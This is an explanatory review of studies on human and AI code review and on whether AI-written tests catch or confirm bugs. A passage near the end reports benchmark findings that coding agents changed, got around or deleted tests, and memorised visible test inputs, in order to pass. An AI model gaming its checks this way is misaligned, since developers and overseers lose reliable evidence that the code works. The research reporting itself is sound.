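Evidence from real projects suggests that human and AI reviewers notice different problems. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo raised only 10% of the 447 issues that human reviewers had raised, although it made about 2.4 times as many comments. The overlap was even smaller in a study of newer models and a different kind of file. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), Yang, He and Zhou studied changes to the text files that contain a project's instructions for coding agents. AI reviewers running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised between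 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised.

Because AI and human comments overlap so little, a reviewer who kept searching as usual should gain a lot from an AI's comments. The small overlap also makes it less likely that GPT-4 found only what people would have found anyway. But neither study started from a known list of defects, and many human comments concern design choices or project conventions, which an AI may overlook more often than plain errors. GPT-4 found 42% of the injected defects in the small programs, so the overlap there may have been much greater.

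### Did the AI's comments narrow the search?

Tufano and colleagues think that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out. Their main evidence is that, across all 24 reviews, developers without AI commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review.

Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines with AI as without it, but reviewers without AI differed more in which lines they chose. For the Java number converter, three reviewers without AI raised a total of eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented. Three reviewers who started from the GPT-4 review raised three such issues.

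Some of this overlap was unavoidable because everyone who reviewed a program with GPT-4's help received the same comments and kept most of them. Their reviews would have looked alike even if each person had gone on to search the whole program. Comparing only the comments that people added themselves would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report where in the program those were.

The number of issues people added roughly indicates how much they were still searching. Without AI, people reported 7.7 issues. Each program had four injected defects on average and people typically found half of them, so about 5.7 of the 7.7 were other issues. People who started from the complete review submitted 9.6 issues, including 4.0 from the comments provided, so they added 5.6 of their own. They apparently found about as many other issues as people without AI.

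With the GPT-4 review, people added an average of 4.7 issues, fewer than without it, but GPT-4 had probably already raised some of the issues they would otherwise have written down. These averages give little sign that reviewers stopped looking, although they may have looked mostly near the existing comments. The AI's comments could have caused people to miss defects, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

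Later descriptions of the experiment differ. Crupi and colleagues, two of whom worked on it, call starting from an AI review "counterproductive" because it makes reviewers overlook problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) more cautiously reports that reviewers' attention shifted but they were no better at detecting severe issues. The second description fits the data better, because people with the GPT-4 review found the same share of injected defects as people without it.

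A loss of variety could still matter when several people review the same change. Two reviewers who work separately may find different defects. If both start from the same AI review and keep most of it, the second reviewer may add less.

### Time and confidence

There was no sign of the hoped-for time saving from the AI reviews. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without AI, 56 with the GPT-4 review and 57 with the complete review. The medians were closer, at 37, 42 and 50 minutes. Because the differences were not statistically significant and the team had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements as errors, the results don't show that an AI review slows people down either.

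Reviewers who started from the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote everything themselves. Tufano and colleagues suggest that the extra time went into reading, understanding and checking the AI's comments.

A similar problem appeared at Meta in late 2024. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomized trials of a tool that read reviewers' comments and wrote patches to address them. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the original code. When Meta collapsed the patches by default, the slowdown disappeared. The tool wrote patches rather than review comments, but both gave reviewers more material to check.

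The reviewers who started from an AI's review didn't save time. This is mildly reassuring about overreliance, because reviewers who simply accepted the AI's comments would probably have finished sooner.

Reviewers with the GPT-4 review found no more injected defects than reviewers without it. They felt slightly more confident (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.5), but the difference was not significant, so there is no clear sign that the AI's comments gave them a false sense of security.

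But confidence also didn't reflect a large improvement in defect detection. With the complete review, reviewers reported about twice the share of injected defects, yet their confidence averaged only 3.8. They had no way to know that the list was complete. Tufano and colleagues add that a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer understand the program, which may be what confidence mostly depends on.

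### Does any earlier comment steer the reviewer?

People may react the same way to comments from a colleague. Most review tools let reviewers see what others have already written, and an experiment from before AI reviewers tested whether this distracts them. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers each reviewed one of two Java code changes online. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out a bug, and the rest saw no comments.

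Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. The comment revealed one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then checked whether people found the second bug of that type and whether they missed the bug of the other type.

The comment on the first change was about a value that could be missing (*null* in Java), which would crash the program. Reviewers often ignore this possibility because they expect other parts of the program to have checked the value. The comment on the second change was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returned the wrong answer.

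| Change | Bug to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing value (same type as the comment) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| 1 | Corner case (other type) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| 2 | Corner case (same type as the comment) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| 2 | Missing value (other type) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

People who saw the comment about a missing value were about five times as likely to find the second bug. The researchers describe the bug as 12 times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. None of the other differences was statistically significant.

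Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of problems they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from other bugs. The evidence that comments work as reminders is strong, at least for this one type of bug, but the evidence that they don't distract reviewers is weaker. Across both changes, 63% of reviewers who had seen a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who had not. With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

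In a separate word test, about 70% of the participants were swayed by words that had just flashed on a screen, so the group wasn't unusually hard to influence. If comments strongly distracted reviewers, the study should have had a fair chance of detecting it.

The two experiments are compatible. One comment from a colleague is not a complete review, so the next person still has reason to search all of the code. A list of nine comments from an AI looks more like a complete review. This could explain why an AI review would narrow the search when a single comment did not, but nobody has compared the two directly. It would also help to show people the same list under a human's name and under an AI's name, to test whether the source matters.

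Given the reminder effect, an AI comment about one unchecked value might lead the reviewer to find others like it. The GPT-4 experiment could easily have missed this benefit because Tufano and colleagues did not inject matching pairs of defects to test for it.

### A review up front or on request

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of giving reviewers AI help at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and could search the changed code, the rest of the project and the written requirements. GPT-4 in the earlier experiment had access only to the program.

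The assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems for one pull request, but for the other it responded only when the reviewer asked something. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues, so that people would read all the code without first seeing the AI's assessment.

Most participants preferred to have the review up front, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted more control. But one participant shared Tufano and colleagues' worry about the up-front review: "I feel like maybe I could miss something else".

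Another participant was more optimistic and guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues relied on interviews and observation and did not count the defects people found, so their study can't show who was right. People may prefer an up-front review because it makes the work easier, whether or not it improves the result.

The preference for using the AI on unfamiliar code may be a concern, because reviewers who don't know the code need an overview most but are also less able to notice what the AI has left out. In an interview before the trial, one developer described the opposite risk, underreliance. If automated comments contain too many false alarms, "you stop reading them" and miss the real issues.

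Participants also thought the up-front review would help most in teams where people skim a change and approve it. The GPT-4 experiment didn't test this, because its participants spent about 40 minutes on a small program even without AI. Real reviews can be far more superficial, and Yang and colleagues found that 72% of the changes to agent instruction files received no substantive review. An AI review could still help in such cases, even if it adds nothing when people review carefully.

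### Newer models and real changes

No one appears to have published a replication of the GPT-4 experiment with a newer model. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still cited the original as its controlled evidence on how AI reviews redirect people's attention.

The experiment also differs from ordinary code review. Participants reviewed whole programs they had never seen, while reviewers at work usually look at a change to a project they know. The programs were short and needed no specialist knowledge. None of the defects caused an obvious crash, which was realistic, but the mix provides little evidence about vulnerabilities in particular.

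A more accurate AI reviewer would change the result even if people behaved the same way. If its review contained 80% of the defects instead of 42%, and the human reviewer added nothing, the submitted review would still contain far more than the 50% that people found alone. If the human reviewer also searched independently, the total would rise to 90%. Relying entirely on the AI would therefore reduce the share of defects found by 10 percentage points, compared with 29 at GPT-4's level.

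That calculation again assumes that people find half of the defects the AI misses. If a better AI finds all the easy defects, the rest will be harder for people too, and a careful search will add less than 10 points. The search may still be worth the time if the remaining defects include a serious vulnerability. Reviewers would then be searching long stretches of code for a rare error, and would seldom find anything to show them that the search is worthwhile. Tufano and colleagues' complete review comes closest to this situation, but it left no injected defects to find, so it can't show how well reviewers would have searched for the last few.

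## What do reviewers do with AI code and AI comments in real projects?

In real projects, developers don't use most of an AI reviewer's suggestions. People review AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones, though usually alongside an AI reviewer. At one company that set out to double its output with AI, the share of changes with any human comments fell by almost half. Most of these figures come from records of project activity, which rarely show what people missed.

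### What project records leave out

GitHub and similar platforms store every comment, edit, approval and merge, along with the time and the account behind it. Researchers can therefore measure how often authors change their code after a comment, or how long a pull request stays open, across hundreds of thousands of real changes. The experiments on code review had a few hundred participants at most.

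But the records don't show how closely reviewers read the code. A reviewer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who approves it unread. The records also rarely show which changes were wrong, since a bug that everyone missed isn't recorded until somebody runs into it. Researchers therefore can't calculate an overreliance rate from these records.

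Account names also don't always show whether a person or an AI wrote something. People can post an AI's comments or submit an agent's code under their own names, and researchers will usually count both as human work.

### AI suggestions that nobody uses

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation was about a specific block of changed code. An AI agent wrote the first comment in 56% of them.

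Reviewers on GitHub can suggest replacement code in a comment, and the code's author can apply it directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit moved the same line closer to the suggested code and remained in the merged version. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of the 25,673 human ones.

Developers adopted a smaller share of the AI agents' suggestions than of people's, but the agents made so many more that the totals were similar, roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. The adoption rates are hard to compare because people may offer replacement code only when they are sure of the fix. They offered it in 21% of the conversations they started, while AI agents did so in 57% of theirs.

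An AI suggestion can be useful even if the developer doesn't use it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unused AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. In 24% of cases, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. The most common reason for not using a suggestion was that it was incorrect or would have broken the code (28.7%). Another 16.4% were unnecessary.

These replies show that developers catch some bad advice. Measuring overreliance would also require knowing how many of the 14,600 adopted suggestions were wrong, which Zhong and colleagues did not check. They found that adopted AI suggestions lengthened the code slightly more than human ones did (by 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09), but that does not show whether the code was correct.

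Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI started got no reply, compared with about half of those in which one person reviewed another's code. When an AI commented on human-written code, the author fixed the code without replying about a quarter of the time, which leaves roughly 60% of these conversations with neither a reply nor a related change.

Some developers may have read those comments and judged them wrong, and others may never have looked at them, so the lack of response could also reflect underreliance.

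### Trusting what the AI doesn't mention

Developers who turn down five out of six AI suggestions can still rely on the AI to have found everything important. The adoption rate doesn't measure this because it covers only the comments that the AI made.

Suppose an AI reviewer leaves six comments on a change but misses a vulnerability elsewhere in the code. The author adopts one suggestion and rightly rejects the other five. A colleague sees that the AI has reviewed the code, checks only the six places it commented on, and approves the change. The adoption rate is 17%, but the colleague has still overrelied on the AI if checking the rest of the code would have exposed the vulnerability. A study of comments can't count this failure because the repository contains no comment about the vulnerability.

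In a case study at the home appliance company Beko, a developer warned that reviewers may assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Tufano and colleagues tried to measure this danger in their GPT-4 experiment, with unclear results.

### The review bot at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) is a case study of three software projects that adopted a review bot running on GPT-4. The researchers analyzed 4,335 pull requests, including 1,568 from after the projects adopted the bot.

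Beko required authors to label what they had done with each comment. They marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as "resolved", meaning that they had implemented the suggestion. Zhong and colleagues found a much lower rate, 16.6%, but they compared the suggested code with the final code instead of relying on authors' reports.

The labels may overstate how many comments developers implemented. They imply about 1,040, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits after review comments. One commit can address several comments, and the two counts may not cover the same pull requests. Still, the researchers acknowledge that some developers may have marked comments "resolved" without implementing them.

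The average number of human comments per pull request hardly changed overall, but it moved in different directions in the three projects:

| | Human comments per pull request, before and after the bot | Average time until closed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2h 48m → 4h 38m |
| Project 2 | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6h 06m → 3h 07m |
| Project 3 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 20h 22m → 30h 51m |
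| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 | 5h 52m → 8h 20m |

Project 2 looks most like overreliance, because people commented much less and closed pull requests in half the time. But developers may have fixed problems the bot pointed out before a colleague looked, leaving less to comment on. The researchers would have needed to know how many defects got through review before and after the bot was introduced to tell these explanations apart. The study also had no comparison projects without the bot, so other changes at Beko could have caused any of these shifts.

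### When Meta's reviewers saw AI fixes

Meta used a comparison group when it tested AI-written fixes for problems that human reviewers had raised. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, when reviewers could see the fixes, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at the changes.

Showing AI-generated fixes to reviewers at Meta slowed reviews because the reviewers vetted the fixes, which is some of the best field evidence that people do check AI output. After Meta collapsed the fixes by default for reviewers, code authors applied a fix for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% when reviewers could see the fixes. The reviewers' checking made no clear difference to how many fixes the authors used.

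It may have affected which ones they used. Meta called these experiments safety trials, but all the safety metrics measured time, and the researchers did not report how many applied fixes were wrong. The second design saved reviewers time by leaving the first check of each fix to the author, and nobody measured whether more errors got through.

### Who reviews AI-written pull requests?

Several researchers have used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with more than 456,000 pull requests and reported that projects accept agents' work and people's work at very different rates.

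In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used this collection to study 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review.

That figure mostly reflects which projects the pull requests came from. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Those projects may review little of their code, whoever writes it.

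The shared projects allow a fairer comparison:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one person commented | 30% | 31% |
| **Of those with a recorded review:** | | |
| Only people commented | 8% | 25% |
| Only AI commented | 58% | 53% |
| Both commented | 34% | 22% |

People took part about equally often in both cases but were much less likely to be the only reviewers of an agent's work. This matters because a reviewer who sees an AI's comments first may search the code differently.

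Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests as instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of those on human-written ones. People wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, not counting instructions to AI agents or commands to other automated tools.

This gap may overstate the loss of human scrutiny. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a person's code explains it to the author, but may simply tell an agent to fix the same mistake. Duma and colleagues would count that comment as an instruction. The remaining comments also include brief ones such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), which may involve no scrutiny.

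Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if someone had read it carefully before approving it. They also didn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes. Unlike the experiments with false labels, their study can't show whether reviewers reacted to AI authorship or to differences in the code.

Zhong and colleagues found that conversations ran 11.8% longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. Some of the extra discussion had little to do with the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained about the empty offer.

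*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that projects accepted 74.1% of agent contributions without modification. Much of that code may have been correct. A more worrying result is that occasional contributors were more likely than a project's core developers to merge agents' code without running the automated checks.

### Did working with agents make reviewers less careful?

Comparing agent-written with human-written changes can't show whether working with agents has made reviewers less careful with both. Psychologists call this loss of care *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works.

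Awan (2026) tested this idea in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* by following 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents came into use. This is the only one of these repository studies to compare reviewers with a control group. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

Awan also followed 228 developers in projects without agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way, so the change isn't good evidence of complacency.

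The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group being studied. Suppose reviewers approved 60% of code changes without asking for revisions before agents arrived and 75% afterward. If the share in projects without agents rose from 60% to 74% over the same period, only one percentage point of the 15-point rise could be attributed to the agents.

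Awan concludes that broader changes in software development explain the decline in review better than agents do. Developers who worked with agents also had 76.8% longer pull request descriptions and did slightly better on all three measures of testing. The longer descriptions may not reflect more effort, since an agent can write them.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it counts against the idea that having agents in a project makes its reviewers careless. It does not rule out a broader effect of AI, because developers in the control projects could have used AI assistants that left no trace in the records. If AI hurried reviewers everywhere, for example by giving them more code to read, both groups would have changed together, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would have removed the effect.

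### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the volume of code overwhelmed reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written.

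The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests on which human reviewers wrote comments also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

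People kept reviewing. By a rough calculation, the total number of reviews with a human comment rose by about two thirds because there were so many more pull requests, and reviewers ran out of time to comment on the rest. Company policy also explains some of the decline in the share of reviews with a human comment, because late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. In those cases, the company had decided to rely on the AI, so no individual reviewer was relying on it too much.

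Reviewers did not review AI-written changes more lightly than others. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, those with the AI label were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Like Awan's result, this suggests that review became lighter for all pull requests.

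The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-labeled change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does make a large increase in obvious failures unlikely.

But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. A path check that lets attackers out of a permitted directory could stay in the code for years, because ordinary users would never trigger the flaw. The reversal rate is also a share of all pull requests, so the rapid growth in pull requests could hold the rate down even as the number of reversals rose.

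### What reviewers say about their own checking

Researchers can use surveys to ask reviewers about their attention, which repositories don't record. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The team worked at Microsoft, and the paper does not name the company they studied.

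Among respondents who answered questions about using AI for review, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Even so, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

When respondents saw an AI comment on a pull request they were reviewing, 89% said they had checked whether it was valid or relevant, and only 4% mostly ignored such comments. But 23% had used AI to generate comments and post them automatically, without editing.

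Still, about 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Both this view and the worry could be justified, because an AI may find problems that a reviewer would have missed while also leading that reviewer to look less closely elsewhere. Nobody counted the defects, so the survey can't show which effect was larger.

People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". About 35% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Among those who could compare, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 19% said less often.

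Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Many engineers in the LeadDev survey named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck, but that survey deserves less weight because its sponsor sells AI code review.

The interviews also suggest why busy reviewers find it hard to decide where to look. Reviewers used to check a trusted colleague's code less strictly than a newcomer's. One said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's, because they can't tell how much of the code the colleague submitting it has read. Another described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in the way people usually view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix.

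## Do AI-written tests catch the bugs in AI-written code or confirm them?

AI-written tests can catch bugs or confirm them, depending largely on what the model is given. When given only faulty code, it often writes tests that treat the fault as correct. Its tests catch more bugs when it works from a description of what the code should do, though they still miss many. This matters for overreliance because people often take passing tests as a reason to accept code, and coding agents now write many of those tests themselves.

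### Inputs and oracles

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The *test oracle* is the part that specifies the expected answer. It is usually an *assertion*, a line such as "the shipping cost equals 0", and the test fails if the assertion is false.

Suppose a shop gives free shipping from 50 upward and charges 5 on smaller orders. An AI assistant writes this function:

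```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The condition should be `total >= 50`. As written, a customer whose order comes to exactly 50 pays for shipping. If the programmer now asks for tests, a model that reads the code may assert that `shipping(50)` equals 5, because 50 is not greater than 50. That test passes because it matches what the code does, including the bug. When someone later corrects the function, the test fails, and the correction looks like a mistake.

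Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four kinds by running each one on a faulty and a correct version of the code. For the shipping function, the four kinds look like this:

| The test asserts that | Faulty code | Correct code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 50 ships free | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
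| An order of 50 pays 5 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| An order of 80 ships free | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| An order of 80 pays 5 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The fault-enforcing test and the weak test together run every line of the function, and both pass. A tool that measures *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, would therefore report 100%. Yet coverage is still the main measure used in research on AI-written tests, according to *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026).

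Tests that record what code already does are useful as *regression tests*, which help programmers notice when a later change breaks that behavior. They do harm only when the recorded behavior is wrong, which is more likely in code an AI has just written than in code people have used for years.

### Copying the code

Most tools for writing test oracles give the model the code it is supposed to test. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that 75% of the approaches it examined include the code in the prompt and 30% include a specification.

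Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether faulty code influences a model's judgement of what is correct. Using code and tests from 24 Java projects, they injected faults into some of the code and asked four models whether a given assertion was right. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions when shown correct code and 47% when shown faulty code. The other three models also accepted fewer correct assertions when shown faulty code, with drops of 7 to 16 percentage points across all four.

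Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models mainly capture what the code does. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that faulty code biases models toward its actual behavior. The wrong assertions were not designed to match the injected faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would accept a test that confirms a bug, such as "an order of 50 pays 5". It also doesn't show how often a model would write such a test, because the models were given only correct code when they wrote assertions themselves.

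The names in the tests also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced descriptive names with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. A model can infer from a name like "free_shipping_from_50" what the code should do, even if the code does something else.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had models write the tests. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 470 short programming tasks with five different prompts. They counted a test as right if the correct program passed it, and then checked whether the right tests caught a faulty program for the same task. That faulty program was the one shown in the prompts with faulty code. The figures below are averages over the three sets of tasks:

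| What the model saw | Tests that were right | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

Adding faulty code to the description cut the share of correct tests from 72% to 47%. The share of bugs caught fell much less, from 69% to 63%, because a single correct test is enough to catch a bug.

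Models that saw only the faulty code still caught 42% of the bugs, so they were not simply copying it. They may have recognized what the function was meant to do. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its researchers made small edits that changed what programs did, such as making a loop stop one step early. Many of the tests that models then wrote still matched the original behavior, according to Charoosaei and colleagues' summary. Such tests would catch an accidental bug but would also fail after a deliberate change.

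Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on real projects and report that faulty code cut bug detection by 47%, from 13.5% to 7.1%. A bug counted as caught only if every test the model wrote for the task was correct. If one correct test is enough, the drop is from 35% to 31%. The comparison covers only 41 of the 993 tasks they tried, because the models wrote no correct tests for most of the others.

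### Misreading the rule twice

A model can write a wrong test without copying anything if it misreads the requirement. If it takes "from 50 upward" to mean "above 50", it will write `total > 50` in the function and then write a test that expects a charge on an order of 50. The test passes because it contains the same misunderstanding as the code, and an AI reviewer might share it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) argues that agreement between AI-written code and AI-written tests is not evidence of correctness. It cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently by different people still tended to fail in related ways. Some requirements are easy for anyone to misread, so a second author reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

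There is little direct evidence on whether a model carries the same misreading of a task into both its code and its tests. Huang and colleagues measured how much the share of correct tests fell when models wrote them beside faulty code instead of correct code. It fell by 17 percentage points on average when the faulty code came from other sources, and by only 8.5 when it was the model's own. The smaller drop could itself result from shared misreadings, since a model that misunderstands a task may write wrong tests even beside correct code.

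Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, come closer to the case where AI writes both the code and the tests. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had a language model write the tests. They measured whether a test *triggers* a fault, meaning its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and whether it *detects* the fault, meaning its oracle also flags the result as wrong.

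The tests triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers selected them, but detected only 1% to 2%. In more than nine out of ten cases where a test made the program go wrong, no oracle flagged the error.

Hamidi and colleagues used unusually hard faults. They began with 73,785 faulty programs, removed the 43,272 that were easiest to expose, and kept only the hardest of the rest for each task and model. AI-written tests would therefore catch far more than 2% of the mistakes models ordinarily make.

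The researchers then hid the code and asked a model to write new oracles from the task description, using inputs known to trigger the fault. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. The gain appeared only when they selected tests by how many small injected faults the tests caught, not by coverage.

Hiding the code helped, so copying explains part of the failure. But most of the faults the tests triggered still went undetected, which suggests the model often couldn't work out the right answer from the description either. It may have misread the descriptions, or they may have been too vague.

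Besides wrong oracles, tests can also lack the inputs that expose a bug, which is why about two thirds of the hard faults escaped. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found the same weakness in older models. Among the defects missed by tests that ran, 75% were missed because of missing inputs. For the shipping function, tests that use only orders of 20 and 80 will miss the bug even if their expected results are correct.

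### Keeping only the tests that pass

Many test-writing tools run each new test and keep it only if it passes. Meta's TestGen-LLM, for example, accepts a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, according to Sion and April. This filter removes broken tests, but it also removes tests that fail because the code is wrong. It would discard a test asserting that the faulty shipping function ships an order of 50 free, and keep one asserting that shipping is charged.

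*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) examined such tools, including CoverUp and Codium CoverAgent, on buggy human-written code. It found that the tools could reject tests that revealed bugs and keep tests that confirmed them.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and injected small faults into the changed code. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model that saw both versions of the function could write a test that caught it. They then gave Claude the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. Claude wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass.

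| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Overall, about four tests confirmed the fault for every one that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the researchers reversed a check for a missing setting, so the function raised an error when called normally. Claude's test asserted that a normal call should raise an error.

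The table includes fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. Claude didn't know which behavior was right, and the procedure pushed it to accept the behavior of the code it was given. Lack of skill at writing tests doesn't explain the low numbers, since a language model had already written a revealing test for each of these faults when it could see the correct code.

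The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects. Because they put the same fault back into each later version, it is not very surprising that between 83% and 91% of the tests still confirmed their fault at the end of the period studied. More worrying, the projects' own tests later caught only 36% of these faults in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

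Coding agents can also change tests that already exist. Sion and April describe ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Agents frequently changed or got around the tests, and some deleted them. The tasks were built to provoke this, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. Sion and April also cite SpecBench, in which leading agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden tests that combined several features. Some of the agents' programs had memorized the visible test inputs.

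### Tests that check very little

An agent's test may also pass because it checks almost nothing. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied the test files in the 33,596 agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues had examined for reviews. They searched the added lines for assertions and found that 80.2% of the 86,156 changes to test files had weak oracles or none.

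That figure understates the tests' quality, because a change to an existing file may leave good assertions in place without adding new ones. Files the agents created are a fairer measure, and the share of these with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better.

The classification also depends on an assertion's form, which has little to do with whether the assertion is correct. Asserting that `shipping(50) == 5` would count as strong because it compares a value, even though the test would pass with the bug and fail once it was fixed. A test asserting that `ships_free(50)` is true would expose the bug but count as weak.

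A test can also check a stand-in for the real code. Programmers use *mocks* to replace components that are slow or awkward to run in a test, such as a database or a payment service. If a test of the checkout page replaces the shipping function with a mock that always returns 0, the test can pass even if the real function is wrong. Mocks are often sensible, for example to avoid charging a real credit card, but a passing test is good evidence that the real code works only if the mock behaves like the component it replaces.

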